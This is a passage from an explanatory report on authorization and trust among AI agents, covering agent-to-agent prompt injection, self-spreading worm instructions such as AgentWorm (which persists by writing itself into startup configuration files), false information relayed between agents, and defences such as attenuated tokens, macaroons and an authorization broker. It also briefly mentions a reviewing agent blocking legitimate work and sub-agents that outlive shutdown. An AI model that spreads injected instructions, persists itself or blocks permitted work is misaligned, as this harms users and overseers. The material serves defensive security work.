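Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen anyone use the attack in practice. Its two successful demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but it reports no success rate. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products meant to stop such attacks.

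With the r-commands, a trust file exposed the machine that accepted calls. When ruth ran `rsh ucbmonet cat results`, ucbkim only displayed what came back. A malicious ucbmonet could have sent her a false file, but could not have made ucbkim run a command by putting one in the output. In Unit 42's example, the caller is the victim because it interprets the replies and can act on them with its own tools. A map of which agents can reach which others therefore needs arrows in both directions between any two agents that converse. In the six-agent company, Calendar could reach nothing with its own permissions, but its replies to Mail might influence what Mail did next.

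A signed Agent Card would have proved that the financial assistant was talking to the research assistant it had chosen. Unit 42 recommends signed cards against impostors but acknowledges that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. Its main recommendation, much like that of Kasselman and colleagues, is that the user confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel. Confirmation would probably have prevented the share purchase, but it would have been less useful against the clarifying questions unless the company treated every answer to a peer as a sensitive action.

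Unit 42 also suggests that the client compare each incoming message with the user's original request and end the session if the topic drifts. This should catch an instruction to buy shares during a search for news. But it might not catch a dishonest research assistant that asks which stocks the customer already owns to get information it can exploit, because an honest assistant could reasonably ask the same question.

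### Instructions that copy themselves

A malicious instruction can also include a command to pass it on to other agents. Morris II, an early demonstration whose name recalls the 1988 worm, did this by email. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), each assistant that processed the message leaked data and forwarded the same text to the next. A later attack called Prompt Infection spread similar instructions among the agents of a single system. Both attacks worked only while the receiving agent was processing the text, and neither persisted in an agent between sessions.

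Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, demonstrated a more persistent version on OpenClaw, in an isolated network. The instruction spread in three stages:

1. **Installation.** An infected agent persuades another to copy the instruction into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
2. **Execution.** At the next start, the agent reads the file as part of its own standing instructions and carries out whatever harmful task the attacker included.
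3. **Spread.** The copied text also tells the agent to send the instruction to others whenever it posts in a shared channel.

Like the lines that intruders added to .rhosts files, the copied text preserves the attacker's access after the original message is gone. But in this case, the agent adds the text to its own file.

The infection succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when the infected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. Chains of infection continued for up to five steps. They tended to break when agents passed the instruction on as text, because each model reworded it slightly and the copies lost essential parts. Sharing a web address avoided this, since every victim fetched the same page.

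Even a modest success rate can sustain an outbreak. If each infected agent contacts n uninfected agents and infects each with probability p, it causes `n × p` new infections on average. The number of infected agents tends to grow while this is above 1. At 63%, two new contacts per agent are enough. A particular chain of five steps would succeed only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10), but an agent in a busy group chat starts many chains at once. A defence that reduced p to 5% would stop an outbreak among agents with ten new contacts each, but not among agents with thirty. The real success rate would also vary with the model and fall as fewer uninfected agents remained.

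OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely in the tests. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had enabled the critical controls, though private configurations may differ. An adapted version of the attack also infected another program, Hermes Agent, at a similar rate, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between different agent programs through files they reload.

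False information may spread more reliably than instructions, because no agent has to disobey. Wang and Mannby let an attacker mislead one agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second. The second agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases (99%), even when it ran a model that had resisted direct manipulation. It was never wrong when the first agent was honest or when it could read the original source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* compares this sort of spread to lawyers repeating a fabricated citation in good faith. Software that looks for agents behaving suspiciously would find nothing, because each agent after the first accurately reports what it was told.

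### Identity, intent and permission for each action

Specialists disagree about how much proof of identity is worth if a verified agent can do all this. Unit 42 calls for agents to present verifiable credentials before a session begins, as the foundation of secure communication between them. *Delegation Without Trust* goes further, requiring cryptographic evidence connecting every step of a delegation to a grant from a human. But such evidence would exist in the invoice case, because someone at the company did authorise Bookkeeping to approve invoices.

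*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the identity systems now being built for agents on the web will show who is making a request but not whether to grant it. That is a fair description of Payments' position, but Payments cannot observe intent. It receives a request and perhaps an explanation written by the same misled model. In practice, checking intent means comparing the request with what a person originally asked for, and a vague instruction such as "deal with this month's invoices" is consistent with many different requests.

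A third position is to decide on each action separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls authentication "necessary but insufficient". It proposes that each decision draw on a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the request came from. For the fraudulent invoice, the first record shows nothing wrong, but the second shows that a stranger's file led to the request.

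The second record is hard to use because once a model has read an invoice and an order together, nobody can say for certain which of them led to a particular request. The company could be cautious and treat everything Bookkeeping does afterwards as influenced by the invoice, but Bookkeeping reads invoices all day, so this would cast doubt on all its work. The company would need a more specific rule, for example that an invoice may affect the amount of a payment but never the bank account it goes to.

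Safin and colleagues tested how much a signature adds when the attacker controls the agent that signs. They replaced their reviewing agent with a program that held the signing key and approved everything. Requiring a signed approval then made no difference, while an independent rule about what was permitted stopped every unsafe action. The design nearly guaranteed these results, because a valid key produces valid signatures and the rule agreed with the researchers' own labels of what was unsafe. But the results still illustrate that a system which checks only signatures gives the signer's full authority to whoever can direct the signer.

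Identity can do harm if the wrong part of the system relies on it. In an experiment in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, one of four sub-agents secretly had a risky goal. Swapping the labels that showed each sub-agent's model family made the main agent almost three times as likely to obtain the risky advice. When another sub-agent contradicted that advice, the main agent still followed the risky advice in 72% of cases on average. Such contradictions were fairly rare, and another language model did the scoring, so the exact figure is uncertain. Of the three defences tested, hiding the labels from the main agent helped most consistently. This supports having ordinary software check identities, and not giving them to the model as a reason to believe what a peer reports.

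There is still a strong case for verifying identity, partly because rules about actions depend on it. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a university course in which the instructor's agent may announce a new deadline but a student's agent may not. The two announcements could be identical, so even a better model could not tell them apart by reading them. A receiving agent can apply the rule only if it knows whose agent is speaking. In one of the paper's tests, models refused to lie when asked to, but passed on a false statement that their user had presented as fact.

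Identity also helps after an attack. Bookkeeping's signed requests show which agent asked for the fraudulent payment, and the company can cancel only that agent's certificate. But that may not be enough if Bookkeeping has already delegated work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them, and that permission changes have to interrupt work in progress instead of waiting for the next task.

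These measures work better against a malicious agent than a misled one. Excluding Unit 42's research assistant would end that attack if its operator could not return under a new name. Excluding Bookkeeping would remove an agent the company needs, and its replacement would open the same invoices. The signed request identifies Bookkeeping but not the stranger who wrote the hidden text. To find the stranger, the company would also need a record of what Bookkeeping had read before making the request.

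## Limiting the authority one agent passes to another

A company may not be able to stop a stranger's invoice from misleading one of its agents, but it can limit what a misled agent can do. In the earlier example, an agent reconciling travel expenses gave each of its ten sub-agents a copy of the office worker's token, so the sub-agent that converted currencies could open every file. The agent could instead have given each sub-agent a new credential that covered only that sub-agent's task.

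### Authority that can only shrink

Security specialists use the word attenuation for narrowing authority each time someone delegates it. If S_(n-1) is the authority one party holds and R_n is the authority requested for the next party in the chain, the next party receives

`S_n = S_(n-1) ∩ R_n`

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, which is everything in both. The next party therefore gets a permission only if the previous party held it and the request included it.

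Suppose ruth asks an agent to arrange a meeting, and at 14:00 the agent starts a sub-agent to look for free times:

| Party | Request | Authority received |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | None | Read and change her calendar, read and send her mail |
| Ruth's agent | Read the calendar and send mail until 17:00 | The same as the request |
| Sub-agent | Read and change the calendar for ten minutes | Read the calendar until 14:10 |

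The sub-agent cannot change the calendar because ruth's agent could not, and it cannot send mail because nobody requested that permission for it. Time limits follow the same rule. If ruth's agent has access until 17:00, a ten-minute request at 16:55 would give the sub-agent only five minutes. No agent receives more access than ruth had, however long the chain becomes. Under the r-commands, by contrast, an intruder's access could grow at every step.

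The rule prevents a sub-agent from getting more authority than its parent holds, but the sub-agent still gets all of that authority if the request covers it. A compromised sub-agent that writes its own request will presumably ask for as much as it can, so the parent or, better, a fixed policy has to decide what to request.

The rule also applies only to authority that passes along the chain. In the company with six agents, Payments has its own permission to pay invoices, so Bookkeeping can get an invoice paid just by asking. To bring payments under the rule, the company would have to remove that permission and make each payment depend on authority that a person had passed down through Bookkeeping, perhaps for one month's invoices up to a fixed total.

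*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that uses intersections in a second way. The developer, the operator and the system itself each set limits on an agent, and the agent may do only what all three allow. A union of their permissions would let the most permissive of the three override the others. The design is stricter about delegation than the formula above. A parent can create a child only if the child's permissions are a strict subset of its own, so the child has at least one fewer. The system also limits the length of the delegation chain, and a child's credential cannot outlast its parent's.

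### Token exchange

OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a central server issue the narrower credential. For the calendar example, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Ruth's agent sends the authorization server its own token, evidence of the sub-agent's identity, and a request for permission to read the calendar.
2. The server checks both identities and applies the company's rules.
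3. The server issues a new token, which works only at the calendar service and expires in ten minutes.
4. The sub-agent presents this token to the calendar service, which checks the server's signature and the permission.

In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "aud": "calendar",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": "14:10",
  "act": {
    "sub": "time-finder",
    "act": { "sub": "ruths-agent" }
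  }
}
```

The first "sub" field names ruth, whose authority the token carries. The "act" field names the sub-agent now acting for her, and the "act" field nested inside that one names the agent that acted before, with further layers for a longer chain. Under the standard, the nested names are only for information, so the calendar service may base its decision on ruth and the current agent but not on the earlier ones. A company that wants to refuse requests passed through a particular agent therefore has to apply that rule at the authorization server, before the token is issued.

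*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) favors such tokens over letting an agent use ruth's own login, because the tokens let the service's logs show who gave the authority and which agent used it. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

Token exchange lets the server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so the new token could be as broad as the old one. Every delegation also requires contact with the server, which adds delay. South accepts the delay in exchange for central control and simpler revocation. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, Uber exchanges tokens at each step and carries the chain of names from the person to the tool. Okta, which sells a product for companies that can't build this themselves, adds that most will never have the engineers to do so.

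### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced the format in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. The code for each restriction, or caveat, serves as the key for the next:

`sig_0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`

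`sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)`

If one office server holds both ruth's calendar and her mail, the procedure is:

1. The server calculates sig_0 from a secret key K and an identifier for this grant.
2. It adds the caveat "read the calendar or send mail, before 17:00" and calculates sig_1. It gives ruth's agent the identifier, the caveat and sig_1, but not sig_0.
3. Ruth's agent adds the caveat "read the calendar, before 14:10" and uses sig_1 as the key to calculate sig_2. It gives the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and sig_2.
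4. The sub-agent sends all of this to the server with its request. The server, which knows K, repeats the whole calculation and compares the result with sig_2. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

To remove the second caveat, the sub-agent would have to present sig_1, but it has only sig_2 and cannot reverse the hash to recover sig_1. If it changes the wording of a caveat, the server computes a different signature. It can add a third caveat, even one that reads "may change the calendar", but this gives it no new authority because the first two still have to hold. The chain of hashes therefore enforces the intersection rule.

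A basic macaroon is still a bearer credential, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within its caveats. Any service that checks macaroons itself needs the secret key, which would also let it create them. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one.

| | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the authority | The authorization server | Any holder |
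| Contact with a server at each delegation | Required | Not required |
| Record of the agents in the chain | In the token | Only if someone adds their names |
| Guarantee that authority never widens | Depends on the server's rules | Built into the format |

South considers token exchange the better fit where one organisation manages everything centrally, and macaroons or Biscuits for looser networks of agents that delegate often.

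### Keeping the decision away from the model

Narrow credentials only help if something other than the language model enforces their limits. *Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August 2026, sets a test for this that assumes an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. To pass, a system must still prevent the agent from exceeding the authority it received, reject a stolen credential used from another program, and log which chain of delegation led to each action.

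To meet that test, a system needs a policy enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks each action against a rule before allowing it. South recommends separating it from the service that makes the decision. A gateway in front of the company's tools might hold each request until a central service allows or denies it, so that security staff can change the rules in one place. The gateway can also accept a detailed token from an agent and present an ordinary API key to an old service that accepts nothing else, so the agent never needs to hold the key.

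Berkeley's rsh server also made its decision outside the caller's control, but it decided only whom to admit, not which commands to allow.

*Delegation Without Trust* considers four threats. In the first, the confused deputy, injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds. In the second, a thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere. The third is an agent that injected text leads to obtain or use permissions its task does not need, and the fourth is a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task requires. The paper derives eight requirements from these and rates nine existing standards against them:

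| Requirement | Standards that the paper rates as fully providing it |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuits |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuits |
| A token works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE and others |
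| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation promptly reaches every enforcement point | None |
| Tamper-evident logs link each action to a chain of delegation | None |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuits |

The ratings are judgements from reading the specifications, and some are debatable. The paper notes that no standard requires the last item, because a developer can always let a model decide when to use a well-designed token. But the table suggests why adopting one standard is not enough. SPIFFE, for instance, can prove which agent is calling and replace its keys, but it does not narrow what the agent may do.

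### What four frameworks provide by default

The same paper examines three popular libraries for building agents, along with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol:

| Framework | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | Open to all four threats |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Open to all four threats |
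| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Open to all four threats |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Partial protection against token theft, open to the other three |

The three libraries met none of the eight requirements. None of them claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to meet the requirements themselves. A careful developer could build a safe system with any of the three, but many may assume that the library already handles authorization.

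Only the LangGraph result comes from running code. The test used a script instead of a model, which was reasonable because it was checking whether the library would stop a bad request, not whether a model would make one. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, cited in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults and found that two other toolkits also failed to check each call's actual values before running it.

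The assessment of MCP is less reliable in its details, because two of the paper's tables conflict on whether the protocol partly covers automatic key changes, revocation and logging. Both tables indicate that MCP does not narrow authority at each delegation, which is the point that matters most for chains of agents.

### Results for an authorization broker

The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. It combines the two mechanisms described above. Every delegation goes through the broker, as in token exchange, and a keyed hash protects each token's restrictions, as in a macaroon. The broker ties each token to the workload identity of the agent that receives it, and only that agent may delegate further. When an agent calls a tool, the broker checks the token, the agent's identity and the restrictions without using a model, then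 logs the delegation chain.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple system that follows what they consider common practice. It passes one broad bearer token unchanged to every sub-agent and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against that system and failed against the broker. The other results were:

- The broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction, presenting an expired token, and using a token whose parent someone had revoked.
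- It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.
- In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average. With the shared bearer token it could carry out all 8,100 actions in the environment.
- Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token about 5.4.

These results show that the design works as intended, but they are weak evidence of how much safer it would make a real company. Any correctly written keyed hash should reject random forgeries, so the 200,000 attempts mainly test for programming mistakes. The environment was synthetic, and the researchers chose both the 8,100 actions and the size of each sub-agent's task, so they largely determined the ratio between the two figures. They put more weight on the fact that a sub-agent's reach under the broker depends on its task and does not grow when the company adds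 tools. This follows from the intersection rule and is probably the best reason to adopt it.

The check appears to add little to the total delay, since a model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or longer to respond. A broker on a separate machine would add a network round trip, which would normally take far longer than the check but would still be short compared with the model's response time.

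One attack did succeed, in which the thief presented the victim's workload identity as well as the stolen token. The researchers expected this, because the broker relies on another system to establish which program is calling. The broker also relies on its own key staying secret, since anyone who stole that key could issue any token.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides this kind of control. They have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They also have not released its code, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the results.

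### Misuse within the permission

The broker blocks a confused deputy attack only when the attack needs an action that the token doesn't allow. It cannot detect a bad purpose behind an allowed action. The attack in the test presumably failed because the attacker wanted something outside the sub-agent's narrow grant.

Even if both agents stay within their permissions, a stranger might still obtain confidential details from ruth's calendar. With ten minutes of access, her sub-agent can read every appointment she has. The stranger might send an invitation with hidden text that leads the sub-agent to include a confidential meeting in its report. The same text, copied into the report, might then lead ruth's agent to mail the details to the stranger.

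Finer permissions would help. If the sub-agent could see only which hours were free, it would have little worth stealing. If ruth's agent could write only to the people she had invited, it could not send anything to a stranger. Many services don't offer permissions this precise. NIST describes the permissions in traditional access tokens as static and coarse, and points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program ask for more specific permissions.

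Other designs, several of them described in *Delegation Without Trust*, try to control where the values in a request come from. CaMeL, from 2025, works out a plan from the user's own request and confines the agent to it. PAuth, from 2026, links permission to the task the user asked for, so that a service can verify that a value in the request arose legitimately and not from injected text. This might enforce the rule that an invoice never determines which bank account receives the money, but a believable invoice for too large an amount could still get through.

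### Predicting what a task needs

Someone has to set each agent's permissions before anyone knows exactly what it will do. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) requests public comment on how to give an agent only the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

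If the grant is too narrow, the agent has to stop and ask for approval. South's example is an agent that manages an advertising budget. One instruction to move money towards the most effective advertisements could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to sensibly approve one by one. South recommends setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets, and having the service enforce them.

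For less routine work, South suggests that the user approve a general aim, such as booking travel for a conference, and that software translate it into specific permissions. An AI model could do the translation. It may misunderstand the aim, but a fixed system then enforces the permissions, and an administrator can inspect them. This is safer than letting a model judge every action, provided the model translates the aim before reading anything an attacker could have written.

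An agent could also start with very little authority and request more when it needs it. With a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the request goes to the user's own device, and the agent can continue with other parts of the task while it waits. This works for occasional exceptions, but frequent requests would bring back the problem of people approving them without reading them.

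### Revoking authority along a chain

If ruth cancels her agent's access, the sub-agent's access should end too. AgentKernel treats the chain as a tree, so cancelling one agent's identity cancels everything below it. An authorization server that issues every token could do the same if it records which token came from which.

Offline narrowing makes cancellation harder because the original issuer may not know that the narrower tokens exist. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems. The difficulty depends on who checks the tokens. A single server that checks its own macaroons can cancel a whole chain at once by rejecting every token based on the same original identifier, but it cannot easily cancel one branch. If many services check tokens independently, each must receive notice of the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages that deliver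 this notice almost immediately, but only to services that have joined.

Short expiry times limit the damage when revocation is delayed. South considers them a poor fit for fast-moving agents and suggests also limiting how many operations a credential allows. This would work only if services kept a joint count of operations. If an agent with a limit of 20 operations gave copies of its credential to ten sub-agents, and the service counted each copy separately, the sub-agents could perform 200 operations.

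South warns that after an organisation cancels a compromised agent's tokens, the agent may still be registered and other systems may still list it as trusted. The organisation therefore also has to delete the agent's identity and remove it from every list of permitted parties, the same job NASA's administrators faced with old entries in .rhosts files.

### Chains that cross organisations

Limiting the authority that agents pass to each other is easiest inside one company. South describes a financial adviser agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single server can issue tokens for all three, and the investment platform has to decide whether to believe that the customer authorized the agent at the bank.

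An IETF project on chaining identity across domains would let the agent exchange one organisation's token for another's while keeping the names of the original user and agent. Signatures can prove that the bank made a statement about its customer, but the investment platform still has to decide whether to trust the bank's statements, just as ucbmonet had to be configured to trust ucbkim's.

The two organisations also need a common vocabulary, because a computer can calculate the intersection of two sets of permissions only if both are described in the same terms. A person would see that the bank's "view accounts" and the platform's "read portfolio" overlap, but the two phrases share no words. Someone has to write and maintain a translation between the two vocabularies, and an error in it could give an agent more access than the customer intended.

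### What the standards cover at the end of 2026

In a paper published by the OpenID Foundation on 7 October 2025, South concludes that existing standards work well for one agent using several tools within one organisation, but have serious gaps once agents delegate to other agents or cross organisational boundaries. South describes this as a problem of transitive trust. A service at the end of a chain should be able to verify every step back to the user, not just the identity of the last agent. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) fairly described the paper as "a call to action", since it sets out the problem and compares methods but does not define a standard.

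According to *Delegation Without Trust*, the MCP authorization specification of 28 July 2026 requires every token to name the server it is for, so a dishonest server cannot use a token it has received to enter another server. This would not have protected the office worker's files in the earlier example, because the peer agent used the token at the file store, where it was meant to work. The specification has no rule for narrowing a token's permissions when one agent passes work to another.

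Many MCP servers also fail to meet the existing rules. A 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which the same paper cites, examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Each of the 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one flaw.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, NIST asks how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how an agent can prove its right to take a particular action. The paper covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference session, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. At that time, NIST was still planning its project to demonstrate working systems.

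In August, NIST pointed to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry details of the original authorization along a chain and help narrow it at each step. NIST promised a second post on principles for lasting designs, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had already issued its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. Such guidance can influence what developers build, but it does not define a token that two companies' agents could exchange.

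The main protections for a single delegation already exist. A server can issue a short-lived token that names the user and the agent, works at one service and requires the agent's key. In August, *Delegation Without Trust* found no standard that combines these properties with a check outside the model and a guarantee that authority narrows at every step. A company can build such a system for its own agents today, but another company's agents probably won't be able to interpret its tokens.

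### Agents that question a request

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as a series of decisions that transfer responsibility and accountability as well as permissions. How much freedom an agent should get depends on the task, including how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. They would put stricter limits on deleting a database or sending an email than on drafting an email. An authorization server could apply the same distinction, for example by issuing a day-long token for drafts and a single-use token for sending.

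Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that comply too readily. People in organisations carry out a certain range of instructions without thinking, and current models do much the same with any request that does not trigger their safety training. If A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding can then pass down the chain unchallenged. The researchers want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to question it or ask a person.

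*Delegation Without Trust* would not count such questioning as a security measure, because an attacker who controls the model can make it stop asking. That is a good reason not to rely on questioning to keep an agent within its permissions. But an agent that has not been hijacked can sometimes recognize that a permitted action is a mistake, which an enforcement point cannot do. A suspicious agent may also block legitimate work, as the reviewing agent did in the experiment by Safin and colleagues. Questioning therefore seems most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment, where an unnecessary question causes only a delay.
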